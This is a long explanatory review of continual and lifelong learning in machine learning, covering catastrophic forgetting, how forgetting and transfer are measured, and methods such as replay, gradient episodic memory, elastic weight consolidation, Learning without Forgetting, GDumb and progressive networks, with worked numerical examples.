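# Knowledge accumulation and reuse in machine learning: what continual and lifelong learning research has established

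## Learning tasks one after another: forgetting, transfer and how they are measured

Continual learning, or lifelong learning, is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn from a sequence of tasks, or from a changing stream of data, while keeping and using what it learned before. People do this routinely. Lampinen (2026) observes in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and that the new concept may clarify some of the old ones. Most AI systems do not learn this way. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* (2026) describes how developers train a large language model once, freeze it and ship it. The model then learns nothing lasting from use, and it begins a second conversation with no trace of the first unless some program has saved notes.

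### Why the order of the data matters

A neural network is a large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the network a few examples, compares the outputs with the correct answers and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which is a list of how much the loss would rise or fall for a slight change in each weight. Using a method called gradient descent, the program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the procedure with the next few examples, often millions of times.

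Training is meant to lower the average loss over the whole dataset, but each step uses only a few examples. A step that lowers the loss on those examples will lower it on the whole dataset only if the examples resemble the dataset, so engineers shuffle the data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, state the assumption behind this, which is that every example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Tasks that arrive in sequence break that assumption. Once the second task begins, every step follows the loss on that task, which doesn't penalise damage to performance on the first.

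The same paper measured forgetting on images of handwritten digits. It used 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle and with 1,000 training images. A network trained for five passes over all the images shuffled together classified 89 percent of test digits correctly. A network trained on the tasks one after another, with five passes over each, averaged 43 percent after the last task. With only one pass per task it averaged 53 percent, so the extra passes lowered accuracy in sequential training, although they raised it when the images were shuffled.

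### The arithmetic experiment of 1989

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff, in 1990, brought this problem to wide attention with similar results. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes McCloskey and Cohen's best-known experiment. They first trained a small network on the 17 "ones" sums, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" sums, from 2+1 to 2+9 and from 1+2 to 9+2, without showing it the ones again. Within one to five rounds of this training, correct answers on the ones fell from 100 to 20 percent. They fell to 1 percent after five more rounds and to zero by the fifteenth.

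People forget too, but more slowly. In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen ran a version of that experiment on a network and again saw its memory of earlier learning collapse. They named the effect catastrophic interference, though it is now more commonly called catastrophic forgetting.

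A network that scores zero on old material can still retain some of it. The early experiments counted an answer as forgotten unless every output of the network fell within 0.5 of its correct value, so a slightly altered memory failed the test just as an erased one did. Hetherington and Seidenberg therefore measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. Often it relearned very quickly, so much of the knowledge must have survived, although later work found cases of more severe loss. French describes a parallel in rats that had learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8. They took as long to switch back to 40 as they had taken to switch to 8, whereas rats that had learned both intervals together switched between them rapidly. French suggests that one reasonable interpretation is that learning the intervals in sequence had erased the first.

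Networks forget earlier tasks because different tasks share the same weights. A network's weights together define a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training on the ones sums finds a point that solves them. Training on the twos then moves the network to a point that solves the twos but may not solve the ones. Even a short move can ruin performance on the ones, because the landscape has what French calls "weight cliffs". Designers cannot simply remove the sharing, since it also allows a network to generalise from the examples it has seen to ones it has not.

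### Stability against plasticity

Any system with a memory faces a conflict between stability, the preservation of what it has learned, and plasticity, its capacity to learn more. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity dilemma. A network with frozen weights is stable but learns nothing, while unrestricted gradient descent learns each new task but worsens performance on old ones. Plasticity can also decline over long training, a problem called loss of plasticity, which is separate from forgetting.

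With unlimited memory and computation, forgetting would be easy to avoid. One could keep all old data and mix it into every later round of training (the full-scale version of what researchers call replay), or train a new network for each task and leave the old ones unchanged. In *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore add a third requirement, scalability, which is the ability to learn many tasks with limited memory and computation. They reject using a separate model for each task as contrary to the purpose of the field. Separate networks are also less accurate when the total size is fixed. On the rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also trained 20 small networks, one per task, each with a twentieth of the hidden units of the single large network. These forgot nothing, but with five passes over the data they averaged only 67 percent, compared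 with 89 percent for one network trained on shuffled data.

### The wider aim: using old learning for new tasks

The founders of the field wanted learners to build on what they had learned as well as retain it. Ring's doctoral dissertation, *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments* (1994), defined continual learning as the constant development of complex behaviours "with no final end in mind". Each stage was to serve as the foundation for the next. Ring's program, CHILD, stored behaviour in a network that added units as it learned, so it could extend a skill by the same procedure that had built it. CHILD solved a set of tasks, then used those skills to learn similar but harder tasks even faster.

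CHILD learned by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode. If a task has no end, a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite. As the policy improves, the agent encounters different situations, so the training data change even within one task.

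Some tasks give a reward at nearly every step, for instance whenever a robot's hand moves closer to a handle. Others give one only at the goal, and such a sparse reward leaves an untrained agent with almost nothing to learn from. Suppose success takes one particular sequence of 20 actions, with four possible actions at each step. An agent that acts at random has about one chance in a trillion of finding it. If the agent already had four skills of five actions each, and the right sequence consisted of those skills in some order, choosing among them at random would succeed one time in 256. This is much of the appeal of accumulated skills, though it assumes the agent already has the right ones. In *Environments for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Chandar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a basketball lay-up, which combines dribbling on the run with a throw. A child learns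 those parts first, whereas reinforcement learning agents, they noted, usually train from scratch on every new problem.

*Learning One More Thing* (Thrun and Mitchell, 1994) describes a learner that faces a family of related tasks and draws on the first n − 1 when learning the nth. *Lifelong Robot Learning* (Thrun and Mitchell, 1995) argues that robots could not learn control in complex settings within a moderate time without this kind of reuse. *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* (Thrun, 1995) reports a small test in which the new task was to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after one training photograph of each. Methods that used only those two photographs were right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of the methods that could also draw on 100 photographs of each of five other objects reached about 75 percent.

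Knowledge about objects in general carried over to new tasks. One method trained a network to judge whether any two pictures showed the same object, which taught it to disregard changes in position and lighting. The benefit shrank as data for the new task accumulated. With 20 training examples, a standard network reached 88.4 percent accuracy and one with transfer reached 90.8 percent. Transfer was also not automatic, as an early version of the comparison network in Thrun and Mitchell's work judged pairs of unfamiliar objects correctly only 53.2 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

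Thrun therefore answered yes to the question in his title, provided the tasks are suitably related. But the learner still had all the earlier photographs when it reached the new task, so the experiment isolated transfer by removing any chance to forget, just as the arithmetic experiment had isolated forgetting. Much of the later disagreement in the field stems from which of these two experiments researchers take as the model of the problem.

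### How researchers score a learner

Suppose an experimenter tests a learner on all T tasks each time it finishes one. Write R(i, j) for its score on task j after training on tasks 1 to i. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato arrange these scores in a square table and compute two summaries from it:

Average performance = the mean of R(T, j) over all T tasks.

Backward transfer = the mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over every task except the last.

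Average performance is the mean score across tasks at the end of the sequence. Backward transfer is the average change in score on earlier tasks, measured from just after training on each task to the end of the sequence. It is positive if later learning improved performance on earlier tasks and negative if it reduced performance, which is forgetting. In the rotated-digit experiment, the sequential network's backward transfer was −0.40, so its scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 40 percentage points.

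Forgetting on task j is usually measured as R(j, j) − R(T, j), the score just after learning the task minus the score after the final task, so that a loss is positive. Pan and colleagues set negative values to zero, which hides any improvement from later learning. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, instead measures the loss from the learner's highest score on a task before the end of the sequence. It also warns that a high average can conceal very uneven results across tasks.

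Forward transfer needs a record of the learning itself. Plot the score on a task, from 0 to 1, against training time, also scaled to run from 0 to 1. The area under this learning curve, AUC, is large if the learner becomes good early. The usual definition in reinforcement learning comes from Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, a benchmark of 20 simulated robot-arm tasks in sequence (ten different tasks, each appearing twice) with a million training steps for each. They compare the area with AUC_ref, that of a learner that starts the same task from scratch:

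FT = (AUC − AUC_ref) / (1 − AUC_ref)

If the learner's area is 0.7 and the reference area is 0.5, forward transfer is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, meaning that earlier learning captured two fifths of the possible improvement. Zero means that the earlier tasks made no difference, and a negative value means that they slowed the learner down. The measure cannot exceed 1, but it can fall far below zero. On an easy task with a reference area of 0.9, a learner with an area of 0.7 scores −2, and one such task can sharply lower the average. A badly tuned reference learner inflates the score, making almost any transfer look good.

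Wołczyk and colleagues also estimated how much transfer to expect. For every pair of tasks, they trained a network on one and then continued its training on the other. For each task in the sequence, they took the best transfer from any single earlier task, and these values averaged 0.46. A learner could in principle exceed this average by combining knowledge from several earlier tasks.

These measures remain in use. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025), for example, reports average performance, forward transfer and forgetting. However, papers define "forward transfer" differently. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define it as the score on a task before any training on that task, minus the score of a randomly initialised network. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), a robotics study, defines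 it as the score at the end of training on a task, minus the score of a model trained on that task alone. A learner that improves quickly but levels off slightly below the model trained on the task alone can have positive forward transfer by the area formula and negative forward transfer by the end-of-training formula.

The table below gives invented scores for two learners that train on task A and then on task B.

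| | A new network for each task | One network for both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Score on A after training on A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score on A after training on B | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Score on B after training on B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Area under the learning curve on B | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Area on B from scratch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average performance at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Forgetting of A | 0 | 0.6 |
| Forward transfer to B | 0 | 0.4 |

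The learner with a new network for each task forgets nothing, but it also transfers nothing between tasks. It has two separate solutions, and a hundredth task would take as much training as the first. Yet it has the highest average performance, the traditional main measure, while the learner that reused what it had learned comes second. Wołczyk and colleagues built their benchmark partly because they thought the field had concentrated too much on forgetting and too little on transfer.

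Researchers disagree about what current AI is missing. Some think the obstacle is still forgetting, and look for ways to protect old knowledge. Others think reuse is the harder problem; Lampinen finds that current language models are weakest at using what they learn in one task to help with the next. A third group thinks learning should never stop, so networks must keep their plasticity indefinitely. A fourth thinks very little is missing, because a large pretrained model with an external memory of notes and past cases can already do most of what continual learning was supposed to provide.

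## The view that forgetting is the obstacle, and the methods that protect old knowledge

A learner can reuse or combine only the knowledge it retains. If learning each new task erases the previous one, a system trained on a thousand tasks has no more to draw on than a system trained on one. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) called the lack of algorithms for continual learning a key barrier to artificial general intelligence. They cited animals as evidence that this barrier can be overcome. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons strengthen and stay strong for months, even as the mouse learns other things. When experimenters selectively erase those connections, the mouse loses the skill.

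Training order alone can cause forgetting, even when the tasks don't conflict and the network has room for all of them. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) tested this with three tasks in simulated 3D worlds, giving each task the same total amount of experience in every condition. Separate networks, each trained on one task, earned average rewards of 29.2, 8.8 and 19.9. One network trained on all three tasks at once did slightly better, with 32.4, 8.8 and 20.6. When the same kind of network trained on one task at a time, in a repeating cycle, its averages fell to 18.0, 5.0 and 10.9.

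### How a step on one task harms another

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the losses on tasks A and B. A training step on B changes the weights by −η g_B, where η is a small step size. To a first approximation, the loss on A then changes by −η (g_A · g_B), where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. The step therefore lowers the loss on A if this sum is positive and raises it if the sum is negative.

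Once the network has fully learned A, g_A is close to zero and this first effect disappears, but the effect of curvature remains. Ignoring interactions between weights, the loss on A rises by about ½η² Σ h_i g²_B,i, where h_i measures how sharply that loss curves upward as weight i moves. The worst damage therefore comes from large changes to the weights A is sensitive to. Because g_B depends only on B's data, it can't be used to identify those weights.

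Large networks do leave room for a remedy. Many different settings of the weights perform equally well, so, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue, a good solution to B probably exists near the solution to A. Training needs something to steer it there. Replay supplies old data, so that A's gradient counts again. Weight penalties discourage movement where A is sensitive. Distillation holds the network's outputs steady and lets the weights move as they may. (Giving each task its own weights also prevents forgetting, but researchers have developed that approach mainly as a way to store and combine skills.)

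### Replay: training on the past again

Replay resembles a process described in the theory of complementary learning systems, which the psychologist James McClelland and colleagues set out in 1995. According to the theory, the brain's hippocampus records new experiences quickly and later replays them to the neocortex. The neocortex learns slowly from a mixture of recent and older material, so it does not train for long on one subject.

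In the simplest artificial version, a program saves some examples from each task in a buffer and adds a few of them to every batch of new ones. Privacy rules or limited storage may prevent this. In 2017, Shin and colleagues therefore proposed deep generative replay, in which a second network, the generator, learns to imitate the old data. A saved copy of the classifier labels the imitations, and the classifier then trains on them alongside real examples of the new task. The generator also has to learn the tasks in sequence, so it trains partly on its own earlier output, and its errors can build up.

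Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used stored examples in another way. They expected a network that trained directly on a small memory to overfit, meaning that it would fit those few examples at the expense of others. Their method, gradient episodic memory (GEM), uses the memory to check each step instead. It computes the gradient g on the new data and the gradient g_k on the stored examples of each earlier task k. If g · g_k is zero or positive for every earlier task, the step goes ahead. Otherwise GEM replaces g with the nearest vector that meets all the conditions. When there is only one earlier task and it conflicts with the step, the replacement is:

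g̃ = g − [(g · g_k) / (g_k · g_k)] g_k

Suppose g = (1, 1) and g_k = (1, −2). Their dot product is −1, so a step along g would raise the old loss. The corrected gradient is (1.2, 0.6), whose dot product with g_k is zero. To first order, a step along it lowers the new loss and leaves the old loss unchanged. Because the rule only prevents the old loss from rising, later learning can still improve performance on earlier tasks.

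On the 20 rotated-digit tasks, GEM averaged 86 percent accuracy after one pass over each task, with backward transfer of +0.05. A network trained on the shuffled data reached 83 percent, and both reached 89 percent with five passes. On 20 tasks drawn from CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, GEM's accuracy rose from 49 percent with 200 stored images to 65 percent with 5,120.

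The worry about overfitting has held up less well. *GDumb*, by Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, collected results from a similar sequence of CIFAR-100 tasks. A method that simply replayed a tiny memory averaged 68.5 percent accuracy, compared with 61.2 percent for GEM.

Replay is harder in reinforcement learning because an older policy produced the stored experience. If the agent now prefers other actions, the recorded rewards no longer reflect what it would receive. CLEAR, a method introduced by Rolnick and colleagues, weights each recorded action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, up to a cap. An action that the old policy chose with probability 0.8 and the current policy chooses with probability 0.4 counts half as much. CLEAR normally trains on equal parts of new and replayed experience. On the replayed part, it penalizes drift in both the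 agent's action probabilities and its predictions of future reward.

On the three tasks in 3D worlds, CLEAR averaged 31.4, 8.0 and 18.1, close to the scores of separate networks. Without the two penalties, it averaged 28.7, 7.8 and 16.6. With a buffer of only 5 million frames for a run of 900 million, it still averaged 30.3, 8.0 and 18.1, so it hardly needed a complete record. But the tasks recurred, so the agent regularly practised each one again, and a single long absence from a task would have been a harder test.

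### Elastic weight consolidation: protecting the weights that matter

Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought replay was impractical when there are many tasks, because the stored data would grow with each one. Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), stores the old weights and an estimate of how much each one matters, rather than old examples.

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights θ given the data. Split the data into two independent parts, D_A for the first task and D_B for the second. Bayes' rule then gives:

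log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on B. The last term does not depend on θ, so training can ignore it. All the information about A is therefore in the middle term, the probability of the weights after training on A. If the learner could compute that term exactly, it could discard A's data without losing any information.

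For a real network nobody can compute it, so EWC approximates it. The term peaks at θ*, the weights at the end of training on A. At a peak the slope is zero, and the simplest description of the surface nearby is a downward-curving parabola in each direction, which amounts to assuming a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. EWC also ignores interactions between weights, which leaves one curvature F_i per weight. It estimates F_i with the Fisher information: the average, over A's examples, of the squared slope of the log-probability that the network assigns to its own answers. A weight that strongly affects those answers gets a large F_i. Changing signs turns the sum into a loss to minimise:

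L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

The constant λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. DeepMind (2017), which developed the method, compared the penalty to a spring on each connection, with stiffness proportional to the connection's importance.

For example, suppose a network with two weights finished training on A at θ* = (1, 1), with F_1 = 10 and F_2 = 0.1, so A depends heavily on the first weight and barely on the second. Let the loss on B be ½(θ_1 + θ_2 − 4)², which is zero whenever the weights add up to 4. The gradient of this loss is the same for both weights, so training without a penalty moves them equally and stops at (2, 2). The table compares this result with the results of using EWC at λ = 1 and of using a penalty with the same average strength applied equally to both weights.

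| | θ_1 | θ_2 | Rise in loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| No penalty | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| EWC | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

With EWC, the network barely changes the important weight and learns B mostly by changing the other one. The equal penalty protects A less well and still prevents the network from learning B. The example favors EWC because it assumes that the loss on A is exactly a parabola in each weight, with no interactions between weights. In a real network this holds only roughly, and only near θ*.

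Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted digits, where every task uses the same images of handwritten digits but rearranges the pixels with a different fixed random shuffle. Networks trained without protection forgot the earlier shuffles. An equal penalty on all weights preserved the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second, as the table shows. EWC learned a long sequence of shuffles with only a modest increase in errors. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found that EWC reduced forgetting substantially compared with unprotected training, though it learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

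In the second test, an agent played ten Atari games in random order, returning to each several times. The experimenters scored each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better), so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, it learned several, though it did not match ten separate networks. Besides EWC, the agent had help from a module that recognised which game was being played, and from a short-term replay buffer and a few reserved weights for each game.

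A further experiment found EWC overconfident that some weights did not matter. The team added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise concentrated on weights with low F_i did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the importance estimates were informative. But noise confined to directions that F rated as completely irrelevant did as much harm as the low-F_i noise, when it should have done none.

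The original method also adds a new penalty for every task, so it needs more memory and computation as the number of tasks grows. Ferenc Huszár pointed out in 2018 that following the Bayesian argument more strictly requires only one penalty, centred on the most recent weights. That version, online EWC, uses less memory and computation and scores about the same as the original on most tests.

### Learning without Forgetting: protecting the outputs

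Two networks with quite different weights can compute the same function, so holding the weights in place may restrict learning more than necessary. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, constrained the network's outputs instead, using only data from the new task.

Suppose a network recognises 365 kinds of scene and must now learn to tell bird species apart. Before training, the program runs the bird photographs through the old network and records its scene probabilities for each one. It then adds output units for the birds and trains only those units at first, before training the whole network on two losses together. One loss penalises wrong bird names, and the other penalises any departure from the recorded scene probabilities. These probabilities are of little use for identifying birds, but they record how the old network behaved on the same photographs.

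The second loss is a form of distillation, a technique for training one network to match another's outputs. It first softens the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. With T = 2, the value Li and Hoiem used, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. This gives more weight to classes to which the old network gave small but not negligible probabilities.

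Learning without Forgetting worked better the more closely the new images resembled the old ones. Li and Hoiem started from networks trained on more than a million photographs. When a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object learned indoor scenes with this method, its accuracy was 55.9 percent on the objects and 64.5 percent on the scenes, compared with 53.9 and 63.7 percent after ordinary training. Bird photographs are a poor sample of scenes, and when a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene learned birds, its accuracy on scenes fell by 8.4 percentage points with ordinary training and by 3.8 with Learning without Forgetting. The fall was smallest, at 1.5 points, when the network also trained on the original scene data.

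### What happens when nobody names the task

By 2018 dozens of methods claimed the best results, often on the same digits, and some did well in one paper and failed in the next. van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, traced much of the confusion to what the learner is told at test time. They divided the ten digits into five tasks (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on) and trained the same network on them in order. They then tested it under three sets of rules:

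- In the task-incremental scenario, the network knows which pair it faces and only has to choose between, say, 2 and 3.
- In the domain-incremental scenario, it does not know the pair, and has to say only whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, which here means even or odd.
- In the class-incremental scenario, it has to name the digit, choosing among all ten.

The figures below are average accuracies in percent over 20 runs.

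| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 |
| Deep generative replay | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 |
| Training on all data so far | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

Every method appears to succeed in the first column, where even an unprotected network scores 87 percent. In the last column, EWC does no better than an unprotected network. A network that recognises only the last two digits it learned scores 20 percent.

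EWC fails there because the scenario requires distinctions the network never learned. No batch of training data contained both a 1 and an 8, so the network never had the comparison it needed to tell them apart. Preserving its ability to tell 0 from 1 does not fix this. Prabhu and colleagues likewise explain that without samples from earlier tasks, a network can hardly learn to distinguish old classes from new ones. Replay lets the network train on old and new classes together.

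This problem does not show up on permuted digits, the task that made EWC well known, when the network only has to identify the digit, from 0 to 9, and not which shuffle was applied. EWC scored 94 percent in this domain-incremental scenario. When the network also had to identify the shuffle, EWC fell to 25 percent, while generative replay scored 92 percent. Learning without Forgetting did badly on permuted digits in all three scenarios, because images under one shuffle provide no information about images under another.

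### GDumb: a baseline that throws its learning away

Prabhu and colleagues tested how much a continual learning method contributes beyond replay, using a deliberately crude program called GDumb. GDumb stores examples as they arrive and, once its memory is full, discards examples from the largest class to keep the classes balanced. It does no training until someone asks for predictions, then trains a new network from scratch on the stored examples alone. It leaves nearly all of the data unused and carries no weights over from one task to the next.

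On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each method saw the data once, could store 1,000 images and had to choose among all ten classes. GDumb reached 61.3 percent accuracy, compared with 41.3 percent for ordinary replay, 49.3 percent for its best published variant and 17.5 percent for GEM. On handwritten digits with 500 stored images, GDumb reached 91.9 percent and the best competitor 87.6 percent. In these tests, a new network trained only on a small sample of the stream was more accurate than continual learning methods that used the whole stream.

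GDumb lost in some settings. When methods could make repeated passes over each of 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, with 2,000 images in memory, GDumb ended with 24.1 percent accuracy and BiC with 46.9. On CIFAR-100 with task labels and a small memory, simple replay reached 68.5 percent and GDumb 60.3. Part of GDumb's advantage elsewhere may come from a modern training recipe, which included mixing patches of different photographs to augment a small dataset. Even so, a high score on a benchmark that GDumb wins cannot show that a method accumulates knowledge, because GDumb accumulates only data.

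*Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) extends the challenge from memory to learned features. It reports that a fixed random transformation of the pixels consistently gave better results than features learned by deep networks designed for continual learning from a single pass through the data.

### Objections to the tests, and the replies

Many of these methods receive information that a deployed system would lack. EWC needs to know when a task ends so that it can measure importance then, and GEM needs to know which task each example belongs to. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, count both as privileged information. They also object to tuning a method's settings over complete training sequences, since an agent with a single lifetime cannot start over with different settings.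 This objection applies to some of the best results for EWC. Van de Ven and Tolias got competitive task-incremental scores from it only after a wide search, which selected penalties several orders of magnitude stronger than usual.

Defenders can reply that the labels are often unnecessary. The Atari agent inferred which game it was playing, and giving it the true label helped only modestly. CLEAR uses no task labels or boundaries, yet it did significantly better than EWC on a sequence of Atari games. People also often tell a system what they want, and Meinert and colleagues accept such instructions as part of ordinary interaction.

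The complaint about toy data applies more to some methods than others. Van de Ven and Tolias warned that images of digits are unusually easy to generate, and left open whether generative replay would work on harder images. In results that Prabhu and colleagues reproduce for CIFAR-10, generative replay scored 15.3 percent, almost the same as the 15.0 percent scored with no protection against forgetting. Replay of stored images scored 41.3 percent with less than a tenth of the memory. Learning without Forgetting, by contrast, was first tested on large collections of photographs.

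Benchmarks have also tended to limit memory strictly but not computation. Prabhu and colleagues point out that GEM is considered a fast learner because it uses each example only once, yet it may have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. They report that unprotected training took 105 seconds, EWC 250 and GEM 5,238. GDumb took 60 seconds on a slower processor, but it would have to repeat that training each time someone wanted up-to-date predictions. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had found GEM faster than EWC on small digit-recognition networks, so the ranking depends on the size of the problem.

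A limit on computation would change which methods look sensible. If there are 20 tasks of equal size and training on one takes one unit of computation, retraining on all the data after each task takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 units. Replay that matches every new example with one old example takes about 40, and unprotected training takes 20. Rolnick and colleagues argue that storage is usually plentiful, and their results with small buffers support this. The argument doesn't apply where data are private or lost, and protecting weights or outputs may then be the only choice.

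The most serious objection to this view is that a learner can remember everything and still gain nothing from it. Rolnick and colleagues inserted a fourth task at various points in a cycle of three tasks, and CLEAR learned it equally well at each point. As they argued, this is evidence that replay does not slow new learning. It also means that longer experience of the other three tasks gave no additional help with the fourth.

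### Which methods remain in use

Of the methods that protect old knowledge, replay has lasted best. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes how developers extend the pretraining of a large language model, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of text. A recipe from Ibrahim and colleagues raises the learning rate again when new text arrives and mixes in a small share of the original text. On models with 405 million and 10 billion weights, it kept the loss of performance on the original text close to negligible. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes a version that also lowers the learning rate gradually afterwards. It calls this version close to a gold standard and reports that it matches full retraining on the old and new data together. OpenAI similarly mixed updates from the pretraining data into the later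 training of InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback.

Distillation is also still used, in a changed form. Hou and colleagues list on-policy self-distillation among the newer methods for continual learning. In this method, a model trains on its own outputs, with a version of the same model as the teacher. Weight penalties have fared worse. Surveys still present EWC as the standard example of its family, but the pretraining recipe contains no such penalty, and *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* judges that these penalties tend to fail when new classes keep arriving and the model must choose among all of them.

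According to Pan and colleagues, the field first concentrated on stability and later became more interested in transfer and plasticity. Hou and colleagues write that the classical methods all rest on three assumptions: learning happens in a training stage before deployment, its results are stored in the weights, and it works by gradient descent on data collected in advance. Newer systems depart from each of these assumptions. Some learn during use, some keep what they learn in external memory, and some train on data the model has just produced.

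## The view that reuse is the obstacle, and the methods that store and combine skills

A learner with a separate network for every task forgets nothing, but it doesn't use what it learned on earlier tasks to learn new ones. Some researchers conclude that retention is the easier half of continual learning and that the field should concentrate on reuse.

Wołczyk and colleagues argue that methods for preventing forgetting usually restrict how far the weights can move, and end up "choking the further learning process". They want forward transfer to become the priority, partly because reinforcement learning needs so much experience for each task.

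Mendez and Eaton (2022), in *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks*, see less conflict between learning new tasks, retaining old ones and working within limited memory. They argue that storing knowledge in self-contained, reusable pieces would help with all three. For example, a robot that can already fetch objects and find its way around a building should quickly learn to deliver a stapler to someone's office.

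Ben-Iwhiwhu, Nath and colleagues (2022), in Andrea Soltoggio's group at Loughborough University, go further in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks*, arguing that a learner may be unable to solve some harder tasks without skills from simpler ones. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen treats interference as much reduced in language models. He reasons that developers train these models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. But he finds no general recipe for carrying what a model learns in one context over to the next. He adds that an AI system might reach a particular goal, such as a new mathematical insight, without any continual learning.

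The main question is whether limiting forgetting is enough to make a system reuse what it has learned. The replay method CLEAR is evidence that it is not, because longer practice on three tasks did not improve its performance on a fourth.

### Starting from a copy

The smallest change to the separate-networks approach is to start each new network from a copy of an old one. Zentner, Julian and colleagues (2021) built a robot learner this way in *A Simple Approach to Continual Learning by Transferring Skill Parameters*. The learner keeps a library with one policy per task. For a new task, it picks a policy and trains a copy of it, so the original never changes. They stored policies rather than past experience because a robot would soon run out of room for the experience, and even a large server would have to process the data to find the relevant part.

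Their training algorithm uses a second network, which estimates the future return from each state. When they copied this network along with the policy, its estimates were far too optimistic for the new task, and the resulting updates ruined the policy before it could adapt. They therefore ran the copied policy unchanged for a while and trained a new estimator on the results before updating the policy.

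Some policies are bad starting points, so the learner abandons a copied policy if it falls too far behind a network trained from scratch. This requires knowing in advance how quickly a network learns the task from scratch, and a robot facing the task for the first time would not have that information.

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, raised a more basic problem with copying. After many tasks, it is unclear which network the learner should copy. A copy starts from only one earlier network, and further training can overwrite whatever was useful in it. They proposed giving the new network access to all the old ones throughout training.

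### Progressive networks: frozen columns with side connections

A progressive network has one column, an ordinary network of several layers, for each task. When training on a task ends, the program freezes that column and adds a new one with random weights. Each layer of the new column receives the output of its own previous layer and, through side connections, the output of the corresponding layer in every older column:

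h(k, i) = f( W(k, i) h(k, i−1) + Σ_{j<k} U(k, j, i) h(j, i−1) )

Here h(k, i) is the output of layer i in column k, W holds the column's own weights, U holds the side connections from an older column j, and f sets negative values to zero. Training changes only W and U for the newest column. The older columns receive nothing from the newest one, so their performance does not change. The newest column can build on the older columns' features, or ignore them if training sets the side connections near zero.

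The drawback is size, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks, while the number of units grows only in proportion to it. If the connections between two neighbouring layers of one column count as one block, K tasks need K blocks inside columns and K(K−1)/2 between them. That makes 55 blocks for ten tasks and 5,050 for a hundred.

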